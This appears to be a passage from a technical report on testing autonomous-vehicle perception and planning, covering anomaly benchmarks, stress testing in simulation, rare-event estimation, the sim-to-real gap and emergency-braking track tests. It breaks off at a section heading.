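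Researchers mainly report three measures:

- **FPR95** is the share of ordinary pixels that the software flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the unusual ones.
- **AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen unusual pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50 per cent.
- **Average precision** is based on precision, the share of flagged pixels that are truly unusual, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds.

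### Why almost every alarm can be false

A detector can have low error rates and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of unusual frames and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of ordinary ones, and that one frame in 10,000 is truly unusual. In a million frames:

| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary | 999,900 | 49,995 |
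| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,090 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are right, or about 0.2 per cent. In general, if *p* is the share of unusual frames, *s* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The false-alarm rate *f* would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.01 per cent for half the alarms to be correct. At ten frames a second, the original detector would raise about 30 false alarms a minute.

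If the software required three alarms in a row and the errors were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.05³, or 0.0125 per cent, and about 41 per cent of the alarms would be correct. But errors in successive frames are rarely independent, as with the box on the motorway.

The same detector is much more useful for searching recordings. Reviewers who looked only at the flagged frames would check about 50,000 instead of a million and still see 95 of the 100 unusual ones.

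### Scores on the camera benchmarks

The best scores on the older camera benchmarks are now high. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 98.7 per cent and an FPR95 of 2.3 per cent on Fishyscapes' pasted objects. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average precision of 92.8 per cent on SegmentMeIfYouCan's web images without retraining the network. A method that trains on example outliers did better overall in that paper's tests.

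A method's rank on one dataset is a poor guide to its rank on another. Shoeb and colleagues compared methods on staged obstacles as of March 2025. On SegmentMeIfYouCan, a method called RbA had the best average precision, 95.1 per cent, while the simplest formula scored 15.7. On a filtered version of Lost and Found, RbA scored 79.3 per cent and came seventh.

Training on example outliers, known as outlier exposure, accounts for much of the progress. In an experiment by Shoeb and colleagues, it raised average precision on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles from 43 to 82 per cent. It also reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary classes by about 2 percentage points, which matters because nearly everything on the road belongs to those classes.

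Some of the scoring rules also make the task easier than driving. Both staged benchmarks score only what lies on the road, so the software doesn't have to find the road's outline itself. When they score whole objects, they discard any predicted region smaller than 50 pixels. In the earlier example of lost cargo, a 30 cm cube covers about 66 pixels at 127 m, the stopping distance on a dry road. At 181 m, the stopping distance on a wet road, it covers about 32 pixels, so a correct detection would be discarded.

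SegmentMeIfYouCan calculates its object scores using the threshold that works best on the labelled test pixels. Developers have no such labels for objects the car has not yet encountered, and Shoeb and colleagues warn that small changes in the threshold can greatly affect some methods.

### Objects in lidar data

STU, a dataset by Nekrasov and colleagues, extends this kind of test to lidar. It has 70 sequences with unusual objects, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards, recorded with a lidar and eight cameras. The researchers staged 68 of the sequences and came across the other two on public roads. They published 19 sequences for development and withheld the labels of the other 51 for testing.

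STU shows the base-rate problem in real data. A scan has around 100,000 points, but only a few dozen belong to an unusual object. One conventional method, which compares the outputs of three networks, had an AUROC of 87 per cent but an average precision of only 5 per cent. The gap arises because average precision, unlike AUROC, depends on how rare the unusual points are.

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) raised the average precision to 61 per cent in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They created artificial obstacles by lifting irregular patches of road in the training scans, and they trained the software to correct its scores for the dominance of common classes such as road and buildings. The table compares their method with two earlier ones on the test set. The last column is derived from the published object scores.

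| Method | Average precision, points | Share of objects found | Share of reported objects that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw class score | 1% | 26% | 1% |
| Three networks compared | 5% | 17% | 8% |
| Li and colleagues | 61% | 26% | 40% |

The new method greatly reduced the number of false objects but found no more real ones than the crudest method did. It found 26 per cent of the real objects in the test set, compared with 50 per cent in the public development set. The test objects may have been harder to detect, or the developers may have made choices that suited the public scenes. The scoring rule is also fairly strict. It counts an object as found only if the predicted and true shapes overlap by more than half, and a car might brake for a less exact outline.

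STU also scores only objects within 50 m, because the main training dataset has no labels beyond that distance. Under the braking assumptions used for the box on the motorway, a car that first detects an object at 50 m can stop before reaching it only if travelling at about 78 km/h or less, so even a perfect score would provide little evidence about motorway driving.

### Lost and Found in fog

The benchmarks described so far mostly test strange objects separately from bad weather. Schmidt and colleagues combined the two by adding simulated fog at three densities to the Lost and Found images. They left the object labels unchanged, so any change in the score comes from the fog.

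The tests on the objects used two segmentation networks, U3HS and Prior2Former. A separate detector classified whole images as unusual or not. The visibility figures below come from the fog formula used earlier for lidar.

| Visibility | U3HS, average precision (FPR95) | Prior2Former, average precision (FPR95) | Fog detector, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 55.8% (26.1%) | 66.6% (16.8%) | – |
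| About 780 m | 51.7% (45.4%) | 67.6% (16.0%) | 60.5% |
| About 390 m | 49.6% (43.8%) | 68.2% (15.3%) | 70.3% |
| About 200 m | 50.1% (40.8%) | 69.6% (17.6%) | 88.2% |

Fog harmed U3HS, and even the lightest fog raised its FPR95 from 26 to 45 per cent. The fog detector did little better than guessing at that density, so a car that relied on it for a warning would often get none. Fog hardly affected Prior2Former, whose average precision rose slightly.

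That robustness may not extend to thick fog, because the densest setting still leaves about 200 m of visibility, more than the car needs to stop from 130 km/h on a dry road. The simulated fog also leaves out the wet road surface and the droplets on the lens.

Schmidt and colleagues tested whether detectors trained on Cityscapes could recognise a change of country or weather. A detector that compared each image with the training images separated Indian streets from Cityscapes with an AUROC of 99.8 per cent. Averaging the U3HS network's own uncertainty over all pixels gave 9.5 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The network was usually more confident on the Indian streets than on Cityscapes, so high confidence did not show that a scene was familiar.

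### ExceptionDrive and its paired scenes

Finding an object is useful only if the car then avoids it. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests planners, the software that chooses the car's path. Each test pairs a scene from nuScenes, a dataset of real drives, with an edited copy containing a generated hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a collapsed road surface. The planner gets the same speed history and navigation command for both scenes, so any change in its path must come from the edit.

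Luo and colleagues paired each of 850 real scenes with each of 21 types of hazard, making 17,850 pairs. They used a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to screen these for suitability, and 3,446 passed. Editing and automated review left 3,181. People checked 168 of these and accepted 163, so roughly 3 per cent of the benchmark may be flawed.

The recorded human path may run through the new hazard, so it can't serve as the right answer. Luo and colleagues instead mark a hazard region on the ground and measure the smallest distance, *d*, between this region and the space the car would sweep through. A path scores 0 if it enters the region and otherwise scores *d*/*d*<sub>safe</sub>, up to 1, where *d*<sub>safe</sub> is the required clearance.

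The best of seven planners, ST-P3, averaged 21 per cent and entered the hazard region in 78 per cent of the scenes. The worst, DrivoR, averaged 5 per cent and entered it in 92 per cent. Impromptu VLA changed its path the most in response to the hazard, by 2.2 m on average, but still entered the region more often than ST-P3.

These figures probably overstate how often the planners would crash, because the test scores one planned path and gives the planner no chance to correct it. If an edit places a pedestrian closer than the car's stopping distance, even a perfect planner may fail. Comparing the planners with a driver who brakes as hard as possible would show how many hazards were avoidable. The section on searching for failures in simulation covers closed-loop tests, in which the scene responds to the car.

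### Long-tail driving sets

Other recent benchmarks use real recordings of rare situations, often called the "long tail" of driving. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) introduces KITScenes LongTail, which has 1,000 scenes recorded over two years, including road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. The main score compares a model's planned path with several labelled paths, which range from good driving to a crash.

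The best model, Alpamayo 2, averaged 5.06. Most models averaged between 3 and 5, a range that Wagner and colleagues associate with ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed. They also compared each model's written reasoning with its planned path. Depending on the model, at least one stated action was missing from the path in 50 to 97 per cent of scenes. When the two disagreed, the written action was usually better. For example, a model might write that it should slow down for a closed lane but plan to continue at the same speed.

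Wagner and colleagues conclude that decision-making, rather than perception, has long been the main obstacle in automated driving. Their results show a failure after perception, since a model whose output mentions the closed lane has evidently detected it. But many of their scenes contain large, familiar things such as roadworks, and the STU results suggest that perception of small, unfamiliar objects is still poor.

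### Hazards that a model could report but leaves out

A model can also detect a hazard but fail to mention it because of the wording of its task. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) compares this to the psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes overlook a person in a gorilla suit.

Most of Shin's study concerns radiology, but one part uses 36 written driving scenes. Each describes a vehicle ahead and a separate hazard, such as a child entering the road. Four language models received each scene with three different instructions, and two of them also judged whether the answers mentioned the hazard.

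| Instruction | Answers that mentioned the hazard |
|---|---|
| Report all hazards | About 100% |
| Report the lead vehicle's status | 58–97%, depending on the model |
| Report only the lead vehicle and nothing else | 8–33% |

The last row is weak evidence of a fault, because the models followed their instructions. The middle row matters more, because the worst model left out the hazard in about four out of ten scenes even though the instruction for that row did not forbid mentioning a child in the road.

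The gaps were larger in radiology. When asked for a detailed assessment of a lung nodule, GPT-4o mentioned a second, life-threatening finding in only 8 per cent of cases. In a smaller test, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 did so in at least 83 per cent, so the problem varies greatly between models. The driving scenes were presented as text, so the results show what models report, not what they can detect in a camera image. The results also do not apply directly to a conventional detector, which checks every image for all its classes.

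As a remedy, Shin also had a second model check reports on 24 radiology cases for omissions. It recovered every missing finding but raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases where nothing was missing. If the false-alert rate were the same on the road, where one frame in 10,000 is unusual, fewer than one alert in 1,000 would be correct.

Luo and colleagues gave a driving model similar help. Another model first checked the scene against ExceptionDrive's list of hazard types and wrote a short risk record. With this record, the driving model chose an acceptable strategy in 71 per cent of cases, up from 52. The test covered the same hazard types as the list, so the result does not show how much the record would help with an unlisted hazard.

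### Known scenes and unequal harm

Once researchers publish an unusual scene, developers can train on it. *UniUGP* (2025), for example, uses Lost and Found and several other rare-scene collections for both training and evaluation. A private test set such as STU's delays such training, but it still contains mainly objects that someone thought to put on a road. A high score is evidence that the software can handle those kinds of object, but it gives no estimate of how many other kinds remain. Developers also cannot convert the score into failures per kilometre, because the makers chose scenes for their strangeness rather than in proportion to how often they occur.

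Pixel scores also give large objects more weight than small ones. Suppose a test contains a sofa that covers 10,000 pixels and a concrete block that covers 66. Software that finds the whole sofa but misses the block detects 99.3 per cent of the unusual pixels. Counting objects instead of pixels would reveal the missed block, but it would still give an empty cardboard box the same weight as the block.

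The harm also depends on what the software mistakes the object for. Nekrasov and colleagues show a chair on the road that a network labelled as a vehicle with high confidence, and Li and colleagues show an armchair that another network labelled as road. A car would probably brake for the chair but drive into the armchair, even though both errors count as missed anomalies.

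## Searching for failures in simulation

In a simulator, braking changes the car's position, which changes what its sensors record next. Engineers call a test with this feedback a closed-loop test. It shows whether an early mistake grows or corrects itself. A recorded scene can't show this because it doesn't respond to the software under test. If the software brakes late for an armchair in a video, the next frame still shows what the original car's camera recorded.

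A simulator can also run thousands of versions of one scene, so a program can choose which versions to try. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks for such programs: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The first task, called falsification, needs only a simulator and a rule that the system must obey. The other two also need a model of how likely each condition is in the real world.

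### Falsification and the numerical margin

A pass-or-fail result gives a search little guidance because it doesn't distinguish a comfortable pass from a near miss. Falsification tools therefore score the system's behavior against the rule using a robustness margin ρ, which is positive when the system obeys the rule and negative when it breaks it.

Suppose an aircraft must stay within 1.5 m of a runway's centreline. If *e*(*t*) is its distance from the line at time *t*, the margin is the smallest value of 1.5 − *e*(*t*) during the run. An aircraft whose greatest distance from the line is 1.2 m has a margin of 0.3 m, and one that strays as far as 4 m has a margin of −2.5 m.

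The search then repeats four steps:

1. The program chooses values for the scenario, such as the time of day and the amount of cloud.
2. The simulator runs the scenario with the system in control.
3. A monitor calculates ρ.
4. The program uses ρ to choose the next values, favouring those likely to lower it.

The search stops when the margin ρ falls below zero or the computing budget runs out. If the budget runs out first, the system may still be unsafe. A search that follows a falling margin can miss a failure that occurs only in a narrow range of conditions, with comfortable margins on either side.

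### TaxiNet and the shadow on the runway

The 1.5 m rule comes from TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its right wing. A neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing did not tell the testers at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they did not know in advance where the gaps in the training data might be.

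They described the tests in Scenic, a programming language for scenes. A Scenic program is like a logical scenario with probabilities attached, and each run produces one concrete scene. Their program varied the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the type of cloud and the amount of rain. It placed the aircraft up to 8 m from the centreline, up to 2,000 m along the runway and up to 30 degrees off course. A second tool, VerifAI, passed each scene to the simulator, calculated the margin and recorded the result.

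Because the aircraft could start far from the line, the testers relaxed the requirement. The aircraft had ten seconds to come within 1.5 m of the line and then had to stay within that distance for the rest of the 30-second run. TaxiNet met this requirement in only 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 randomly chosen runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 per cent. Failures were so common that the testers did not need a guided search to find them.

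Explaining the failures took more work. Plots of the margin against each condition showed that TaxiNet consistently steered poorly in the dim early morning, and that the aircraft veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along it, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted markings. It was harder to understand why TaxiNet also steered badly on some clear afternoons, when the images were bright and sharp.

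The testers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter. The testers then repeated the clear-weather runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, which would be impossible at a real airport, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. In ISO 21448 terms, the shadow was a triggering condition, and the network's sensitivity to it was the functional insufficiency.

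The testers also reran the failed cases using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft obeyed the rule every time, so the failures came from perception, not the controller.

Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network on new simulated images, keeping the number of images the same.

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that obeyed the rule | Runs that left the runway |
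|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes near the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time and cloud, but even the last version still typically drifted several metres at the crossing. It also steered less well than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway.

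Further training on images of known failures can make a system worse. When the testers continued training the second version in the table with extra images of the crossing, its success rate fell from 82 to 73 per cent. Using the same number of extra general images instead raised it to 85 per cent. This supports Koopman's warning that retraining to fix an edge case sometimes fails.

A guided search was useful once failures had become rarer. The testers used cross-entropy sampling, which repeatedly shifts the choice of scenes towards those with the lowest margins. After about 1,200 runs on the version retrained with random scenes, the search was drawing about 79 per cent of its starting points from between 1,400 and 1,600 m. Sampling evenly along the runway would have drawn 10 per cent from that stretch.

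These success rates don't predict how often TaxiNet would work at an airport. The Scenic program was as likely to start the aircraft 30 degrees off course as pointing straight, although aircraft rarely begin taxiing at such an angle. The new training images and the test images both came from X-Plane, so the improvement may partly reflect how X-Plane draws runways.

### Adaptive stress testing at a pedestrian crossing

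Falsification may return a failure so improbable that engineers have little reason to fix it. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. Researchers first used it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

The method treats the search as a decision process in which an opponent picks a disturbance at each step, the simulator moves forward, and the opponent receives a reward. Here the opponent controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the error in the car's sensor readings of their positions and speeds. The car followed a simple driving rule. It had a target speed of 25 miles per hour, slowed for the nearest pedestrian in the road, and ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb.

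The reward had three parts:

- 0 when the car hit a pedestrian;
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance to the nearest pedestrian) if time ran out without a collision;
- −log(1 + *M*) at every other step, where *M* measures how far the disturbance departs from expected behaviour.

The distance term serves as a margin, since it rewards the opponent for bringing a pedestrian closer to the car. Once the opponent can cause collisions, the third part pushes it towards those that need the least unusual behaviour. The penalty for the least unusual collision it found ranged from 1.7 to 62 points, depending on the scenario, which was always far smaller than the penalty for a near miss.

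Koren and colleagues compared two kinds of opponent. One used tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbances and explores the promising branches. The other used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns which disturbances to choose. A total reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

| Pedestrians | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Learned opponent: simulator steps | Learned opponent: reward |
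|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

The learned opponent found a more likely collision than the tree search did in every scenario. Koren and colleagues also report that it needed less than 1 per cent as many simulator steps, but in the middle row it needed 43 per cent. They had multiplied the average length of a tree search by 100 to estimate the steps needed for a reliable result. A single tree search in that scenario took about 18,500 steps to find its first collision, far fewer than the learned opponent used.

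The middle scenario was also the only one from which the designers learned anything about the car. The pedestrian kept walking, and the car hit them because it had ignored them until they left the kerb. The designers could fix this by making the car account for pedestrians on the pavement. In the other two scenarios, the researchers blamed the collision on a pedestrian who had turned towards the car.

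They suggest limiting the search to collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of responsibility. The simulated drivers in UN Regulation No. 157 offer a partial definition, because a search could discard any collision that such a driver would also have had. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) instead adds a reward for resembling recorded human driving, which is generally weighted more heavily than the reward for causing trouble.

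### Stress-testing cameras and lidar

The car at the crossing received positions and speeds with some error added, so the experiment bypassed most of the perception system. Other studies disturb the sensor data itself.

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a neural network that steered a simulated Cessna using one small grey image per second. In 400 ordinary runs under four cloud conditions, the aircraft was never more than about 1 m from the centreline after 20 seconds. By the rule of three, the failure rate in those conditions is below roughly 0.75 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

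The researchers then let an opponent slightly alter the brightness of each pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The search found no failure with changes of up to 0.027. With changes of 0.028, it found a sequence of 26 images that steered the aircraft 10 m off the centreline. With changes of 0.040, it found a sequence of only 11 images that did the same, and this shorter sequence was more likely under the search's probability model.

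These failures are weaker evidence about real runways than the TaxiNet shadow case. A mathematical tool calculated the most harmful change to every image, whereas the effects of skid marks and puddles are not coordinated from one second to the next. Still, the result shows that an ordinary test record provides little information about a network's sensitivity.

Rain is a more natural disturbance. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) added simulated rain to lidar recordings of 123 real scenes in clear weather. Tracking counted as a failure if the system lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 m.

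| Method | Scenes with a failure, rain of 5–15 mm/h | Scenes with a failure, rain of 20–40 mm/h |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of rain effects | 22% | 25% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 32% | 51% |

A third method, which deletes the lidar points that matter most to the detector, caused failures in 69 per cent of scenes. It removed an average of 8 per cent of the points on the affected vehicle, compared with about 0.04 per cent for the search in heavy rain. Delecki and colleagues therefore consider its failures unlikely to occur on real roads.

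The search made up to 2,000 attempts per scene, so the 51 per cent is not the share of drives in which heavy rain would cause a failure. The experiment was not fully closed-loop, because the recorded car could not react. In one scene, the rain made a neighbouring car that was pulling away straight ahead appear to turn into the test car's lane. That might cause needless hard braking, which the study did not simulate.

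An earlier trial on a single vehicle shows why a search over time matters. Removing 15 lidar points at one moment changed the vehicle's estimated heading by almost 180 degrees, so the system predicted that the vehicle would drive the opposite way. The point-deleting method removed 112 points over several moments and made the vehicle undetectable. A test that counted only missed detections would have missed the heading error caused by removing 15 points.

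### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

If the risk has a heavy tail, the most likely failure accounts for very little of it, so estimating the total risk is a separate task from finding that failure.

The simplest method is to sample scenes as often as they occur in real operation and count the failures. If failures have probability *p* and the testers make *n* runs, the typical error in the estimate of *p*, as a fraction of *p*, is about 1/√(*np*). For a failure with a probability of one in a million, reducing this error to 10 per cent takes about 100 million runs.

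Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. The testers draw scenes from a proposal distribution *q* instead of the natural distribution *P*. They count each failure *x* with the weight

*w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

If the proposal produces a certain failure 1,000 times too often, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/1,000. The average weight over all runs, counting successful runs as zero, is then an unbiased estimate of the failure probability.

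Suppose that the proposal makes the one-in-a-million failure happen in 10 per cent of runs and that every failure has the same weight. That weight is then 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. The relative error after *n* runs is √(0.9/(0.1*n*)), or 3/√*n*, so 900 runs are enough for a relative error of 10 per cent.

In practice, the weights vary, because a vehicle in traffic chooses a manoeuvre many times during a run, and the run's weight is the product of one ratio for each choice. To give all failures the same weight, the designers would have to raise the probability of every failure by the same factor. They would need to know in advance which scenes cause failures, which the test is meant to find out.

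Suppose that half of a one-in-a-million risk of failure comes from cars cutting in and half from cargo falling off a lorry. If the proposal distribution concentrates on cars cutting in, these cause a failure in almost 10 per cent of simulated runs, while falling cargo causes a failure in only 1 run in 100,000.

| Cause | Natural probability of failure | Probability under the proposal | Weight of one failure |
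|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting in | 0.5 in a million | Almost 10% | 0.000005 |
| Fallen cargo | 0.5 in a million | 0.001% | 0.05 |

A single cargo failure now counts as much as 10,000 cut-in failures. In 900 runs, the testers have a 99 per cent chance of seeing no cargo failure. They would then report about half the true risk, with an apparent error of only about 10 per cent. Reaching a true relative error of 10 per cent would take about 2.5 million runs. If the proposal never produced fallen cargo, no number of runs would correct the estimate.

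Sandia National Laboratories calls this problem weight degeneracy in a tutorial on the method. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reduces it by mixing dangerous manoeuvres with natural ones, in case the simplified model used to predict danger is wrong. If natural behaviour makes up a share ε of the mixture, the ratio for any one choice cannot exceed 1/ε, but the product of these ratios over many choices can still become large.

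The most likely failures can also help testers choose a proposal distribution, as *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling* explains. A stress test can therefore provide the starting point for an estimate, provided it has found more than one kind of failure.

### From adversarial traffic to a crash rate

Importance sampling has been used for driver assistance since at least *Adaptive importance sampling for probabilistic validation of advanced driver assistance systems* (Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen, 2006), which re-estimated the proposal distribution after each round of simulation. Extending the method to full traffic took much longer because the number of possible manoeuvres grows rapidly with each added vehicle and second.

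*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023, made this practical for much longer drives. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to behave naturally most of the time and to make a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments. The training discarded time steps when no crash was near. In the basic experiment, a 400 m drive on a two-lane motorway, this removed 99.78 per cent of the time steps.

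The trained traffic raised the crash rate from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³ per test, a factor of about 20,000. After weighting, the estimated crash rate agreed with the estimate from natural traffic. The number of tests needed for a precision of ±30 per cent fell from 190 million to an average of 91,000, a factor of about 2,100.

The two factors differ mainly because the weights varied. With constant weights, about 9,300 tests would have given the same precision at the study's 90 per cent confidence level. Unequal weights therefore made the test about ten times as long, a modest increase compared with the saving.

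Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks and reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests. But the method varied only traffic and road layout, so as published it could not have found a problem like TaxiNet's shadow. Feng and colleagues suggest that others could add weather, which would require large amounts of data on how often each kind occurs.

Members of the same group have since proposed an independent safety test based on the method. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator for it. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine the simulated traffic with a test of separate driving skills.

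*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware, an open-source driving system, on simulated city streets in good daytime weather. Autoware passed 6 of 14 skill tests. It did worst with pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing, colliding in 79 per cent of cases. In the simulated traffic it crashed 3.01 × 10⁻³ times per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. The test also revealed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

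Liu and colleagues checked the simulator by comparing the crash rate among its simulated human drivers, 2.93 per million miles, with the rate in Michigan's records, 3.00. This agreement is good evidence that the simulated drivers crash with each other about as often as real ones do, but it does not show how real people would react to a car that stops for no reason at a roundabout.

The crash rate is also a poor measure of perception, because the tests evaluate the decisions of a vehicle whose other functions are assumed to work well enough. For example, the vehicle is assumed to have correctly detected a car cutting in.

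Liu and colleagues argue against concentrating on edge cases, citing a study in which more than 90 per cent of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The figure is a good reason to test ordinary driving. But "unusual" in a crash record means unusual to people, so Koopman's hard-to-detect pedestrians in yellow clothing would count as ordinary.

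### Generating sensor data with world models

Testing perception in a closed loop requires images and lidar data that change as the car moves. A conventional simulator draws them from three-dimensional models, so somebody has to model every object, including rare ones such as a tumbleweed or a dinosaur costume. A generative world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict the next sensor data from the previous data and the car's movements. An engineer can ask it for a scene that no car has recorded, such as Waymo's example of a car-sized tumbleweed.

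Such a scene may look convincing and still be a poor test. A camera image can show a believable tumbleweed while the matching lidar data contains far more points than loose branches would return, which would make the tumbleweed easier to detect in the test than on the road. A generator and a detector trained on the same recordings might also be missing the same kinds of examples. The generator might then give a costumed pedestrian the ordinary human outline that the detector has learned to recognize.

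*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) classifies generated sensor data as synthetic even when the model that generated it learned from real measurements. It describes two studies in which researchers have real data for comparison. One, LiDARsim, rebuilds scenes and vehicles from real recordings to produce lidar data. The other converts simulated images into more realistic ones and compares how a driving system behaves with real, simulated and converted images.

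No such comparison is possible for a scene that nobody has recorded. Developers could test the generator indirectly by withholding all recordings of, for example, flooded roads from its training and then using it to generate some. If the detector missed the same objects in the generated scenes as in the withheld ones, they would have some reason to trust the generator with other unfamiliar scenes. Engineers most need the generator for the strangest scenes, but this evidence would weaken as scenes became less like anything in the recordings.

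### The reality gap

The main objection to all these methods is that failures found in simulation may not happen in reality, and real failures may not appear in simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues call the first error a false alarm and the second false confidence. False alarms waste engineers' time on defects of the simulator, while false confidence can lead to an unsafe car being put on the road.

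A review covered 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, selected from 4,195 publications. About 76 per cent were attempts to reduce the gap, mostly by making traffic, scenes or sensor data more realistic. Some form of measurement or validation was reported in 94 per cent, but the measurements often covered only one aspect, such as how closely an image resembles a photograph. Only 61 studies, about a quarter, reported results of more than one kind, such as both sensor data and driving behaviour.

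A simulator's resemblance to reality matters only if it affects the test result. A simulated road with slightly wrong colours may give the same braking distance as a real one, while a nearly perfect image without the aircraft's shadow would not have revealed TaxiNet's afternoon problem. It is better to judge a simulator by whether a car that passes or fails a test in it would get the same result in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that using real recordings or reducing one visible difference does not establish that the results agree.

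Evidence is mixed on how well simulation results agree with each other and with physical tests. The same driver-assistance system can produce different results in different simulators, or in repeated runs of one simulator. Failures found in simulation may transfer only partly to a physical vehicle. Some researchers test this with small model cars, which are cheap to crash, but success on a model car does not guarantee the same result on a full-sized one.

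Replaying simulated failures on a track is a direct way to find false alarms. It cannot find false confidence unless the testers also replay scenarios that the car passed. In an invented example, a simulator runs 1,000 scenarios, of which 50 would cause a real failure:

| | Would fail in reality | Would pass in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 30 | 20 |
| Passes in simulation | 20 | 930 |

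Testers who replay all 50 simulated failures learn that 20 were false alarms, but they don't find the 20 real failures among the 950 passes. If they also replay 50 passes chosen at random, they have about a 35 per cent chance of finding none of those failures. Choosing passes with small margins would improve their chances of finding some if the simulator had modelled the scene almost correctly, but it would not help if the simulator had omitted the cause of the failure.

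Real events can reveal such omissions. Engineers can recreate a crash in simulation and check whether the system fails in the same way. A later section describes Volvo's simulation of the 2018 crash in Tempe. Engineers can also learn which conditions they had not simulated well enough, as the makers of a lunar lander did after it crashed on terrain that their simulations had not adequately covered.

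## Physical tests on tracks

On a test track, a real car approaches a physical target using its own sensors, software and brakes, so the result doesn't depend on how accurately a simulator renders the scene. However, each run takes time and equipment, so testers can try only a few conditions. Most published track tests concern automatic emergency braking (AEB), which regulators and rating organisations test in the same way on many car models.

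### How an emergency braking test works

The US standard for AEB, known as FMVSS 127, includes a test in which a car drives towards a stationary dummy car. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out the procedure:

1. The testers choose any speed between 10 and 80 km/h (6 and 50 mph).
2. For the last five seconds before the predicted collision, the driver keeps the speed within 1.6 km/h of the target and the car within 0.3 m of its path. At 80 km/h, this approach is 111 m long.
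3. When the car gives a collision warning, the driver releases the accelerator but does not brake.
4. The run ends when the car stops or touches the dummy. Any contact is a failure.

The test takes place in daylight on a dry, nearly level road with good grip. The testers must not drive in rain or fog or towards a low sun, and the sensors must be clean. The car must not pass under a bridge or sign, and nothing else may stand within 7.4 m of its path.

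These controls make results comparable between cars, but they also exclude many of the triggering conditions that a hazard analysis would list. The dry road alone makes the test easier for the perception system. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) calculates that a car travelling at 62 mph on a dry road must start braking at least 146 feet (45 m) before a stationary vehicle. If the car started braking at the same point on a wet road where it could decelerate at only 4 m/s², it would hit the vehicle at about 77 km/h (48 mph).

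Testers usually repeat each condition only a few times. By the reasoning used earlier for test mileage, at 95 per cent confidence, a car that passes two independent runs could still have a failure rate of up to 78 per cent, and one that passes five, up to 45 per cent. In practice, tightly controlled runs tend to give similar results, so a few of them can be good evidence about the exact condition tested. They are much weaker evidence about how the same car would perform if the pedestrian wore different clothes.

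### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

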